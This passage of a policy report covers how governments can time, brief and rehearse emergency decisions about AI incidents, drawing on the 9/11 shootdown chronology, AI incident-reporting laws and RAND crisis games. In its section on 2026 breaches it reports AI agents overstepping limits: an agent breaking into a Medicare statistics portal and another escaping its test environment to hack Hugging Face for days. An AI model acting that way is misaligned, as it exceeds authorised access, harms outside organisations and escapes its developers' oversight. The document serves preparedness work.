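| Report to government | 15 minutes | The data centre's monitoring software alerts the duty officer by itself, with a warning that nobody has checked the alert. |
| Confirmation | 60 minutes | The case moves on with the label "unconfirmed", and the checks continue. |
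| Convening officials | 15 minutes | The call starts with whoever has joined. A deputy speaks for each missing department. |
| Preparing options | 45 minutes | The leader gets the playbook's prepared menu without updates. |
| Decision | 30 minutes | After 15 minutes without contact, officials call the leader's alternate. After 30, the default applies. |
| Transmission | 15 minutes | The sender tries a second channel, and keeps trying until the team reads the order back. |

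In most rows, when a time limit is missed, the case moves forward with a note about what is missing. This matters most for confirmation, because technicians can always find another check to run. Mengesha and colleagues point out that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action. A fixed limit keeps that disagreement from using up the whole four hours. The leader can still refuse to act on an unconfirmed report.

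Officials can also overlap the stages. If they convene the call and draft options while technicians confirm the theft, those three stages take 60 minutes instead of 120, but senior people will sometimes get out of bed for a false alarm.

Sometimes the steps needed to get a decision from the leader will take longer than the time available, even at their fastest realistic pace. Planners then know that the leader can't decide during the event. The leader has to approve a narrow exception beforehand, let someone else decide, or accept that the government won't act.

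### The order of 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission used tapes, logs and interviews to reconstruct how an order to shoot down an airliner moved through the government. The table covers United Airlines Flight 93, the last of the four hijacked planes, which was heading for Washington. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs civilian air traffic control. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, controlled the fighters through its north-eastern sector in Rome, New York.

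| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:28 | Hijackers probably take over United 93. |
| 9:32 | A controller in Cleveland hears a man on the plane say that there is a bomb on board. |
| 9:34 | The news reaches FAA headquarters. |
| 9:36 | Cleveland offers to ask a nearby base for fighters. The FAA's national command centre replies that people well above them have to decide. |
| 9:49 | The command centre asks headquarters about fighters again. The person who answers says everybody has just left the room. |
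| About 9:58 | Cheney reaches the conference room in the White House shelter. He later recalls phoning President Bush about what the fighters should do. |
| 10:02 | The Secret Service begins warning the shelter about an approaching aircraft. |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight back. |
| 10:07 | Cleveland tells the air-defence sector about the hijacking, unaware of the crash. |
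| Just after 10:10 | The sector tells its pilots over Washington that they do not have clearance to shoot. |
| 10:10–10:15 | A military aide says the aircraft is 80 miles away. Cheney authorises the fighters to engage it. |
| 10:14–10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly passes the authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre. |
| 10:18–10:20 | Cheney calls Bush, who confirms the order. |
| 10:31 | The order reaches the sector as an instant message. |
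| 10:39 | Cheney tells Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots have the order. They don't. |

The authorisation took between 16 and 21 minutes to reach the sector, which didn't relay it to the pilots. The sector's commander told the Commission that he didn't pass it on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his officers weren't sure how the pilots should carry it out. The pilots' only instructions were to identify aircraft by type and tail number.

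The Commission estimates that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if the passengers hadn't fought back. After the 10:07 call, the military would have had between 6 and 16 minutes to find the plane, get authority to shoot, and send the pilots an order, which they would then have had to authenticate and carry out. NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped the plane. The Commission doubted this, and the timing supports its doubt, because the order arrived eight minutes after the plane's latest estimated arrival time.

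NORAD had also misremembered how much warning it received. In May 2003, its officials testified that they had learned of the United 93 hijacking at 9:16, 47 minutes before the crash, but the hijacking had not yet happened at that time. Anyone who planned from that testimony would have concluded that the notification system worked, so an AI plan should have software record when each stage begins and ends.

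Faster transmission alone could have made things worse. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard that another hijacked plane was only five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised an attack. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter. The pilots might have recognised it, but on that occasion the slow transmission gave some protection against acting on a poorly confirmed report.

### What failed and what replaced it

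Before the attacks, an air traffic controller who suspected a hijacking would tell a supervisor, and the report would go up through FAA management to a hijack coordinator in Washington. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort, and the command centre would ask the defence secretary's office for approval. If it agreed, the order would go down NORAD's chain of command. The escort was supposed to follow five miles behind the hijacked plane and watch it.

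These procedures were designed for a hijacking in which the plane was easy to identify, there was time to consult everyone, and the hijackers wanted to land. None of this was true on 11 September. Officials also had little recent practice, because the last hijacking that involved controllers, FAA management and the military had been in 1993, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*.

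The quickest notification on the morning of September 11 came when controllers in Boston ignored the procedure and phoned the air-defence sector directly about the first plane, American 11. The sector's commander asked for permission to launch fighters, and General Larry Arnold told him to go ahead and "get authorities later". The sector still had only nine minutes' warning before that plane hit the World Trade Center, and it had no warning of the other three hijackings before those planes crashed. When United 93 was hijacked, controllers in Cleveland asked for permission instead of phoning the military directly, and FAA headquarters never requested fighters.

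The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon also started separate conference calls, and before 10:00 none included the right people from both the FAA and the military. The Pentagon's operators had equipment problems and couldn't find secure phone numbers. The FAA representative who finally joined the Pentagon's call, 48 minutes after it began, had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the FAA's decision-makers. In an AI emergency, the missing party could easily be the developer, whose engineers may have neither a secure phone nor a clearance. Planners should put names and tested phone numbers in the playbook, and decide beforehand what officials can discuss with those engineers on an ordinary line.

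Orders also reached pilots by a second route, and by 10:45 two groups of fighters were over Washington under different rules. The commander of an Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base had heard secondhand that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air, and contacted the agency himself. Agents relayed instructions from the White House, and his pilots took off with permission to decide for themselves whether to shoot. Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they hadn't known about the fighters from Andrews, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters or the Pentagon's command centre had either.

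Later that month, the Pentagon disclosed that two Air Force generals could order pilots to shoot down an airliner if there was no time to reach the president. The FAA kept a conference line, the Domestic Events Network, permanently open so that controllers, security agencies and the military no longer had to set up a call during an attack. In May 2005, when a lost Cessna flew towards the White House, military aircraft intercepted it. Bush was cycling in Maryland and learned about it only afterwards. The new arrangements handled that case without a decision from him, but the Cessna was harmless, so the case doesn't show how they would handle an airliner full of passengers.

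### Before the government hears anything

The delays on 11 September lasted minutes, but in two AI incidents in 2026 the people responsible took days or months to find out what had happened. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses to reconstruct what happened after the break-in.

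OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and didn't notice the message until the following afternoon. A weekend then passed before they began testing whether the flaw was real.

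On 15 September they confirmed it, rated the incident's impact "low", told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The responsible minister's advisers heard on 17 September during a "regular catchup". The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. The country's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after someone in the minister's office asked whether anyone had told it.

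News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It then took at least 29 days to email the government, and the news reached the prime minister's office 9 days later. A deadline for officials would therefore have affected only about a tenth of the delay.

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that OpenAI's email came 84 days after the breach, the figure Prime Minister Anthony Albanese used. That figure counts from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Using either country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

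The slow response probably did little harm in this case. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records or kept its access to the server, and taking the portal offline in July would have prevented little damage. But a message about an agent that was still active would have gone to the same inbox. The "low" rating was also a poor guide to who needed to know, because it described only the damage, and this may have been the first time a rogue AI agent breached a government system.

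The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, went differently because the company noticed it. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, report that an OpenAI agent began trying to leave its test environment around 9 July and was inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 19 June | 11–13 July |
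| Victim finds out | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | By 16 July, from its own monitoring |
| OpenAI realises its agent was responsible | By 12 August | After 16 July, probably on 18 or 19 July |
| Government hears | 11 September, because the victim is a government agency | By 16 July, from the victim |
| OpenAI and the victim first speak | After 15 September | About 20 July |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI said five days later that its own models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also said that the account by Satter and colleagues contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify any. Most of the details about what happened inside the company come from unnamed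 people.

If the FBI had needed to stop the agent on 12 July, it would have been looking for a hacker, while the people who could shut the agent down didn't know it had escaped. A government could shorten this stage by keeping a list of emergency contacts at every major developer and asking all of them at once whether an agent seen in an attack is theirs. A developer can answer quickly only if it can search its logs quickly, and OpenAI needed a retrospective review to find the Medicare breach.

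### Reporting deadlines

California, New York and the European Union each have a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

| | Deadline | Starts when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or the risk | In force since 1 January 2026 |
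| New York (RAISE Act) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU (AI Act) | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code adds limits of 2 to 15 days. | The developer learns that its model was involved | In force since August 2025. The European Commission could enforce it from August 2026. |

Developers that sign the EU code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The EU has separate deadlines for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but has postponed the main duties for those systems until at least December 2027.

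All of these periods start when the developer knows something. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, a five-day limit on 17 August and a 72-hour limit on 15 August. All three dates fall before the email of 10 September, but none of the limits would have applied during the weeks when OpenAI didn't know about the breach. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee, written before SB 53 passed, described the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". The final text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, says 15 days from discovery. Counting from discovery is fairer to developers that look for incidents, but it also gives developers more time if they don't look.

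Neither 2026 breach would necessarily have been reportable in California anyway. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a developer's loss of control is reportable there if it results in death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law. Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers this narrow approach a mistake.

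OpenAI now wants California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would help more than a shorter deadline because it addresses the delay before the conduct is discovered. California can also still improve its procedures, since *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the state as still deciding how to implement the law.

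A report to California doesn't automatically reach the president. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the state's emergency office "may" share it with the governor or the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. In urgent cases, the developer can satisfy the 24-hour rule by telling any suitable law enforcement or public safety agency, even one that has never handled an AI incident. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, says there is no federal plan for what happens after a report arrives.

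Lawmakers designed these deadlines mainly for oversight, and even 24 hours is six times the total time available in the stolen-model example. Emergency planners need a phone call within minutes to an officer who is awake. The caller should have to give only the model's name, what it appears to be doing, whether it is still running and how to reach an engineer. Companies will hesitate to call so early if a mistaken report can count against them in court, so the government could agree not to treat the first call as an admission. It will still receive many false alarms, and will have to pay for enough staff to answer them.

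### What the leader should receive

The leader needs a page that someone can read aloud over a bad phone line in about two minutes. The example below continues the hypothetical case of the theft that began at 11 p.m.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should we disable a foreign server that holds a stolen American AI model? We need an answer by 2:45 a.m. |
| Known | The model left its data centre between 11:00 and 11:30 p.m. The FBI has traced a copy to one rented server. |
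| Not known | Who took it, and whether other copies exist. |
| Confidence | There is about a 90 per cent chance that the server holds the complete model. This rests on traffic records. Nobody has seen the files. |
| Options | Disable the server, which may also cut off other customers. Ask the host government to seize it, which would take about a day. Keep watching. |
| If you don't answer | We keep watching and leave the server alone. |
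| Dissent | The State Department opposes disabling the server, because the host government is mediating in a war. It would call that government first. |

Facts sent to the leader need a source and a time. On September 11, Cheney was told that a plane was 80 miles away when it had already crashed. The Secret Service was relying on FAA information, which may have shown the plane's projected path instead of a radar signal. If so, a note saying this would have given Cheney a reason to ask when anyone had last seen the plane.

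Confirmation also has to come from an independent source. That morning, the FAA wrongly told the air-defence sector that American 11 was still flying, although it had hit the World Trade Center. When the Pentagon's command centre announced on its conference call that the report had "just been confirmed", NORAD agreed. But NORAD was only repeating the FAA's mistake, so two agencies appeared to support a report that had one source.

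Officials need to state likelihood and confidence separately. They might think there is an even chance that a foreign state is responsible, and have either excellent evidence for that estimate or almost none. A directive requires American intelligence analysts to keep the two separate and assigns percentage ranges to words such as "unlikely". That word means 20 to 45 per cent on the American scale but about 25 to 35 per cent on the British one, so it is safer to give the number on a joint call.

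Officials should tell the leader what action will be taken, and when, if the leader doesn't reply. Otherwise the leader may assume that nothing will happen without an answer. Officials also need to report dissent in the objector's own words. If the staff summarise it, the people who want to act may be the ones describing the case against acting.

### Assessments produced by AI

Some of the information that reaches the leader will come from AI, such as an alarm from a monitoring system or a summary of thousands of intercepted messages. A confidence score of 98 per cent means little unless someone has checked how often the system was right when it gave that score before. No such record exists for events that have never happened, so officials have to rely on tests with simulated events.

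Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 transfers a day, catches 99 per cent of thefts and wrongly flags one innocent transfer in 1,000. It will raise about 3,650 false alarms a year. If there is one real theft a year, the chance that a particular alarm is real is roughly 1 in 3,700. If a second, independent check removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps the real one, the chance rises to about 1 in 38. A leader who hears that the system "catches 99 per cent of thefts" will probably think an alarm is much more likely to be real than it is.

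In the brief, officials should therefore report how often similar alarms have been real and whether a person or an unrelated system has checked this one. A second AI tool built on the same model may not count as a separate check, since it could repeat the first tool's error, just as NORAD repeated the FAA's. Officials should also give the model's version and the data it received, because the old accuracy figures may no longer apply if the model has changed since its last test.

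Written summaries are harder to score because a language model can leave out the one message that contradicts the rest and still produce a summary that reads just as smoothly. For every claim the decision depends on, an analyst should check the original evidence and then sign the page. If there isn't time, the brief should list the unchecked claims.

### When the leader can't answer

On 11 September, Bush couldn't reach Rumsfeld for a time, and his line to Cheney kept cutting off. Rumsfeld had gone to the Pentagon's car park to help with the rescue. He joined the main military call shortly before 10:30, after the order had gone out.

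Cheney was not in the usual chain of command, which runs from the president to the defence secretary to the military commander. He said he was acting on Bush's earlier approval. Bush remembered giving it by phone, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, heard Cheney's side of what was probably that call. But no document records the call, and two people taking notes nearby didn't mention it. The White House deputy chief of staff, who hadn't heard about any approval, suggested that Cheney call Bush again, and Bush confirmed the order.

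An alternate needs authority that other people can check. The leader should sign a list of alternates, in order, with the decisions each one may make. An alternate's authority should begin only when an officer can observe a set condition, such as two failed attempts to reach the leader on different lines within 15 minutes. The officer then records the time and the alternate's name and announces both to everyone on the call. If the leader comes back on the line, the alternate's authority ends, but any order the alternate has given stands until the leader cancels it.

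In Britain, the prime minister decides whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner, and ministers chosen in advance can decide if the prime minister isn't available. Tony Blair describes such a case in his memoir, *A Journey* (2010). A passenger jet heading for London had lost contact, fighters were in the air, and he had a few minutes to decide. When the deadline came, he told them to hold back. Moments later the plane, which had had a technical fault, regained contact. This is only Blair's account, but it shows why the default has to be clear, since an official could have taken his hesitation as either a yes or a no.

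No British law specifies who takes over if a prime minister is incapacitated. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care with COVID-19 in April 2020, he asked the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, to deputise for him. Another minister, Michael Gove, wouldn't say who could now order the use of nuclear weapons, only that there were well-developed protocols. The duty officer, the military and the AI company's emergency contact have to know whose orders are valid, or they may refuse a valid one, even if it makes sense to keep this secret from an enemy.

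German law rules out some decisions altogether. An act of 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane that someone intended to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down on 15 February 2006, partly because the constitution didn't let the federal government use the military in this way. The court also held that deliberately killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground violates the passengers' dignity by treating them as objects. It added that officials could rarely be sure of the facts in the time available. The dignity objection didn't apply to a plane that was empty or carried only attackers.

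Germany's constitutional court later relaxed its limits on using military force in disasters, but in 2013 it ruled that the federal government must decide on such a deployment collectively. The defence minister can't order one alone, even in an emergency. A German time budget must therefore allow time to assemble the cabinet, whereas an American or British one can rely on a single alternate.

It isn't clear how far the 2006 ruling would apply to AI. Switching off a runaway model that also runs hospital equipment might foreseeably kill patients, but officials would be aiming at the model, and the patients' deaths would not be the means of stopping it. German planners would need a legal opinion on this before offering a leader the option.

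The ruling also affected whether anyone would carry out a shootdown order. In 2007, the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give one anyway if there were no other way to protect people. An association of fighter pilots advised its members to refuse. Even if Jung had decided within seconds, he might have had nobody to carry out the order, so before a crisis, planners should ask the people who would receive such orders which ones they would consider lawful.

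## Rehearsing and revising the plan

Officials can check whether a playbook makes sense by reading it, but they have to rehearse it to find out whether anyone will answer the phone at three in the morning, or whether the lawyer on duty will approve an order in ten minutes. The cheapest way to rehearse is a tabletop exercise, in which the people named in the plan work through a scenario together and say what they would decide.

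### Running an exercise that tests decisions

Many exercises produce a good discussion but no results that anyone can mark as right or wrong. To test a plan, the organisers need a record of what the plan requires and what the players did.

1. They choose one playbook entry and write down who should make each decision, by when and under which authority.
2. They give each player only the facts that the player's office would have. Some arrive late, and at least one is wrong. If everyone hears the same briefing, nobody has to discover that the FBI knows something CISA doesn't.
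3. They run the first hours in real time, and the event continues while the players talk. If the thief is due to move the stolen model at 3:00, it moves at 3:00.
4. They remove an important official without telling the others, who have to notice the absence and find the alternate.
5. A notetaker records every order, with the time, the person who gave it and the authority that person claimed.
6. Someone who didn't write the plan compares the two records.

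The record below is invented. It tests the earlier playbook entry for stolen model weights, under which the operator disconnects the affected servers for up to four hours.

| Time since the alarm | What the players did | Authority claimed | Comparison with the playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The operator kept the servers disconnected. | Its own written consent | The same |
| 40 minutes | CISA told the FBI. | None needed | 25 minutes late, because the listed number belonged to someone who had changed jobs |
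| 70 minutes | A White House aide told the operator to disconnect the whole data centre, and it did. | "The White House wants this" | Affected servers only, and the aide has no role |
| 3 hours 50 minutes | The organisers had removed CISA's director. Her deputy let the cut-off end. | The deputy thought only the director could extend it | The entry names no deputy |

The old phone number and the missing deputy are faults in the plan. Reviewers should ask why the aide gave the order before they blame the aide. If the aide had learned that the thief was already on other servers, the playbook's limit may be too narrow.

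Players should know what the exercise is testing, as The Cipher Brief advises people who run cyber wargames, but they don't need to know what will happen. In *Hospital incident command groups' performance during major incident simulations*, six Stockholm hospitals that rehearsed their response to terrorist attacks in 2016 learned only the date and approximate time beforehand.

The facilitator also has to limit their help when an exercise is a test. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* covers 31 exercises with American health departments, in which some facilitators took an active part and others a limited one. Active help suits officials who are learning a new plan, but in a test it makes it hard to tell whether the players knew whom to call or the facilitator reminded them.

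Organisers can also spoil a test by stepping in when the plan fails. In the American military's Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. They had some reason to, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise other things, but the later results were weak evidence of whether the fleet could survive such an attack.

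### RAND's games

The largest published set of AI crisis exercises comes from RAND. Its researchers adapted a method called "The Day After", which they had used first for nuclear proliferation and then for cyber conflict. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a cyber exercise about a war between Iran and an American-led coalition. Researchers ran it six times between January and June 1995, revising it as they went.

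In the AI version, ten to sixteen players usually act as the president's senior security advisers for two hours. They discuss a crisis, learn that it has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. By late 2025, RAND had run 52 of these games across nine scenarios, according to Girven, one of the researchers. RAND now says on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations.

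RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven games that researchers ran between June 2025 and April 2026, the most recent with published results. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND staff played members of the Principals Committee. In the scenario, China first ran an influence campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, then physically attacked AI infrastructure.

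The players struggled to identify who was behind the campaign in time to respond, because they couldn't easily separate real protest from foreign influence, or a cyber intrusion from preparation for a physical attack. They also saw a gap in authority. State and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems under attack. RAND recommends that the government clarify who has authority over such campaigns and name a lead for those that cross jurisdictions.

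Other games in the series raised related problems.

| Game | Crisis | Runs | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China announces a $200 billion project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year, and an American company says it already has | 6 | A credible way to check the company's claim |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack through robots, vehicles and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and turns out to come from AI agents nobody controls | 4 | Fast attribution, and a response plan written beforehand |
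| Viral Uplift | Someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | 10 | Better biological surveillance and early warning |

The first report in the series was *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants in the ten runs of Viral Uplift disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them.

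Robot Insurgency gives the clearest example of why attribution matters. Players considered the attack an act of war if China had launched it, and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan, but if uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Smith and colleagues also recorded steps that players would take whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. These steps are good candidates for the first actions in a playbook because officials could start them before anyone knew who or what had launched the attack.

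RAND's three games with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France support the case for agreeing on triggers beforehand. Without thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had a conflict of interest, because in the scenario criminals were using a model from a company that the officials' own government had funded.

### What such games cannot prove

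RAND warns that AI-driven influence campaigns might lead to violence faster than the United States can respond. The games can't show this, because the scenario's writers decided how quickly the violence came. The games also can't show that hostile messages succeed when people already distrust the government and AI companies. They didn't test messages on anyone, so that finding is the players' opinion, though it may well be right.

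The finding about state officials has a similar weakness. Everyone played a federal adviser, so the games record what people in that role expected to go wrong with the states. A game with governors and their staff might have shown that the states' plans were better or worse than the federal players assumed.

Who the players were also matters. Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, and analysts filled the rest. One run had only one current or former official among its twelve players. An analyst can see that a plan lacks a legal basis, but may not know how a real treasury secretary would behave with a bank's chief executive on the phone. The researchers also made small changes between runs, which makes it harder to tell whether groups reached different answers because of the people or the scenario.

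The players mostly received options that a fictional staff had already prepared, and nobody had to track down a missing official. The games were designed to find out which playbooks a government needs, and they do that cheaply, but they didn't test an existing playbook. Smith and colleagues proposed giving later players a finished playbook to criticise, which would bring the series closer to the kind of exercise a government needs.

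### The fake election video

Senior officials met in the White House Situation Room in December 2023 to rehearse for the 2024 election. In one scenario, Chinese operatives had used AI to make a fake video of a Senate candidate destroying ballots. In the other, violence broke out at polling stations.

The second-ranking officials of the FBI, the CIA and the homeland security and justice departments spent nearly an hour on the video, four people familiar with the meeting told CNN. They struggled with how to respond, including whether and how to tell the public if they weren't sure China was behind it. One official familiar with the drill said the government was "tied up in knots" on matters like this. It was the first drill of its kind the Biden White House had held in more than three years.

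The officials had difficulty partly because they faced two questions that take different amounts of time to answer. Experts and the candidate can often establish within hours that a video is fake, but finding out who made it may take weeks. A playbook could let officials announce that the video is fake before they know who made it, and could name the person who makes the announcement. Announcing it is still risky, because a federal warning may bring the video to millions of people who would never have seen it, and voters may suspect the administration of helping its own party.

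A similar case came up ten months later. On 24 October 2024, a video spread online that appeared to show someone tearing up ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. County officials called it a fake the same day, and the next day the FBI and two other federal agencies blamed Russia. The response was much faster than anyone would have expected from the drill. The drill may have helped, but the case was also easier, because the envelopes in the video visibly didn't match the county's and the agencies quickly agreed on who had made the video.

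### The AI companies' exercises

AI companies also hold private exercises. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event (reprinted in Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"*, 2026). The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might come from a swarm of agents that escapes a company's internal tests, or from someone who finds a new way to misuse an already available model.

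Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable" but help it prepare for various circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment.

According to Axios, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. This is reasonable preparation for a company, but it does little to help the officials who have to stop the attack. OpenAI's statement is too general to show whether its teams also practise containment. A government would benefit most from a joint rehearsal that measures how quickly each developer can say whether an attacking agent is its own. OpenAI took days to do this in the Hugging Face case.

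### Does rehearsal improve the real response?

Rehearsal probably helps, but there is less evidence for this than the number of exercises would suggest. Researchers can't assign half of a country's officials to rehearse and then cause a disaster to see whether they respond better than the other half, so most studies ask participants what they thought of the exercise or test what they remember from it.

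*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of tabletop exercises for accidents and attacks with many casualties. Only one was a randomised trial, with 83 paramedic students in Thailand, and only two looked at how people behaved in their real work afterwards. None of the 13 concerned the kind of decision that reaches a president.

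One of those two studies comes close to a natural experiment. On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Local health services had held two mass-casualty exercises that March. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, nearly all of them in Manchester. It compared the 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with the 50 who hadn't.

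Only one of 18 measures of the response differed clearly between people who had taken part in exercises and people who had not. Those with exercise experience felt that their training had prepared them better, with an average score of 3.61 against 3.06. They rated their own performance at 4.06, and the others rated theirs at 3.94, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers call their evidence "strong" and "objective", but it consists of people's opinions of themselves, and those who felt that the exercises had helped may have been more willing to answer.

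The survey may also understate the benefit. Some people who hadn't rehearsed followed colleagues who had, which would make the groups look more alike. More importantly, the exercises changed the plan. They tested a new scheme that assigned each hospital a number of casualties in advance, so on the night the ambulance service didn't have to ring round asking for beds. Staff had also found and fixed problems with the blood supply. These changes could benefit everyone, including people who had never attended an exercise.

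The format also seems to have mattered. Among the survey's respondents, 24 of the 28 who attended the live exercise said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who attended the tabletop exercise. The groups are small and eight people attended both, which limits the comparison. But an emergency plan for AI includes physical steps, such as disconnecting servers, and officials should sometimes carry those out instead of describing them.

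The public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing found that the police hadn't corrected a problem revealed by an exercise a year before the attack. The exercise had shown that their force duty officer, who runs the first stage of a response, could be overwhelmed and fail to keep the other emergency services informed. On the night of the bombing, the duty officer was overwhelmed and didn't tell the ambulance and fire services that he had declared a suspected armed attack. Firefighters took more than two hours to reach the arena.

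Repeating an exercise lets organisers check whether they have fixed anything. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports on four Swiss hospitals that each held two exercises at least four months apart. The average time needed to gather the crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5, and the share of expected actions that staff completed rose from 69 to 84 per cent. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from knowing how the exercise worked. Three of the four pharmacies also wrote their first disaster plan after the first exercise, and the study can't separate the effect of the plan from that of practice.

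Practice can also train people to follow a plan when they shouldn't. If British officials had rehearsed their influenza plan more often, they would have been quicker to follow it in 2020, when it didn't fit COVID-19. Some exercises should therefore include a fact that makes the playbook's answer wrong, to test whether anybody notices.

### Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion

Two American exercises predicted later disasters closely, and officials still hadn't fixed many of the problems they found.

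In July 2004, several hundred officials met in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam, which flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. They began a joint plan but left important parts unfinished, including how to move people who had no car. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then put off follow-up work, partly because it couldn't find a small sum for travel. In April 2005, Louisiana made its transportation department responsible for moving people without cars, but the department had done almost nothing about it when Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August.

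Pam helped somewhat during Katrina. Rescuers and medical teams used parts of the unfinished plan, and some of them had met at the exercise. But although the problem of people without cars was known and a department was responsible for it on paper, nobody checked whether that department had started work on it.

Crimson Contagion was a series of exercises that the US health department led from January to August 2019. In the scenario, an influenza virus arrived from China, made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Federal departments disagreed about which of them was in charge, states were confused about how to ask for equipment, and the country couldn't make enough protective gear. A draft report set out these problems in October 2019.

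COVID-19 reached the United States about three months later. The health department led the response at first, and in March 2020 the White House moved coordination to FEMA. States bid against one another for masks.

Officials don't deserve all the blame for this. Three months isn't long enough to build factories or get money from Congress, and the stockpile had been short of masks for years. But they could have decided in that time which department would lead. After an exercise, officials should separate the problems they can fix in a week from those that need money or a new law, so that the difficult problems don't delay the easy ones.

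### Keeping the plan current

Each playbook entry needs one owner, a named official who has the time to maintain it and can require other departments to answer. *From Exercises to Real World Readiness Enhancing Cyber Response* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, describes an exercise for a large city that ended with a report and an improvement plan. A similar plan for AI should give each correction a responsible person and a deadline. If the deadline is missed, the entry's owner reports it to a department head, who must either fund the correction or sign a statement accepting the risk. This process might have brought the transport problem from the Hurricane Pam exercise to the governor in the spring of 2005.

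Entries should also expire, perhaps after three months for phone numbers and a year for everything else. An expired entry should stay in force with a warning until someone renews it, since an outdated plan is usually better than none. But its automatic steps should not stay in force if they depend on something that may have changed, such as an operator's consent or a data centre's wiring.

Some events should start a review before the expiry date:

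- An incident occurs that the entry covers, or should have covered.
- Tests show that a model can do something the entry assumes it can't, such as copying itself without help.
- A supplier replaces a model that the response relies on.
- A court ruling or new law changes who may give an order.

Constantly revising the plan also does harm, because the officer on duty may have learned a version that no longer applies. The plan's owners can correct contact details at any time, but they should release other changes together on fixed dates, unless the existing instruction is dangerous.

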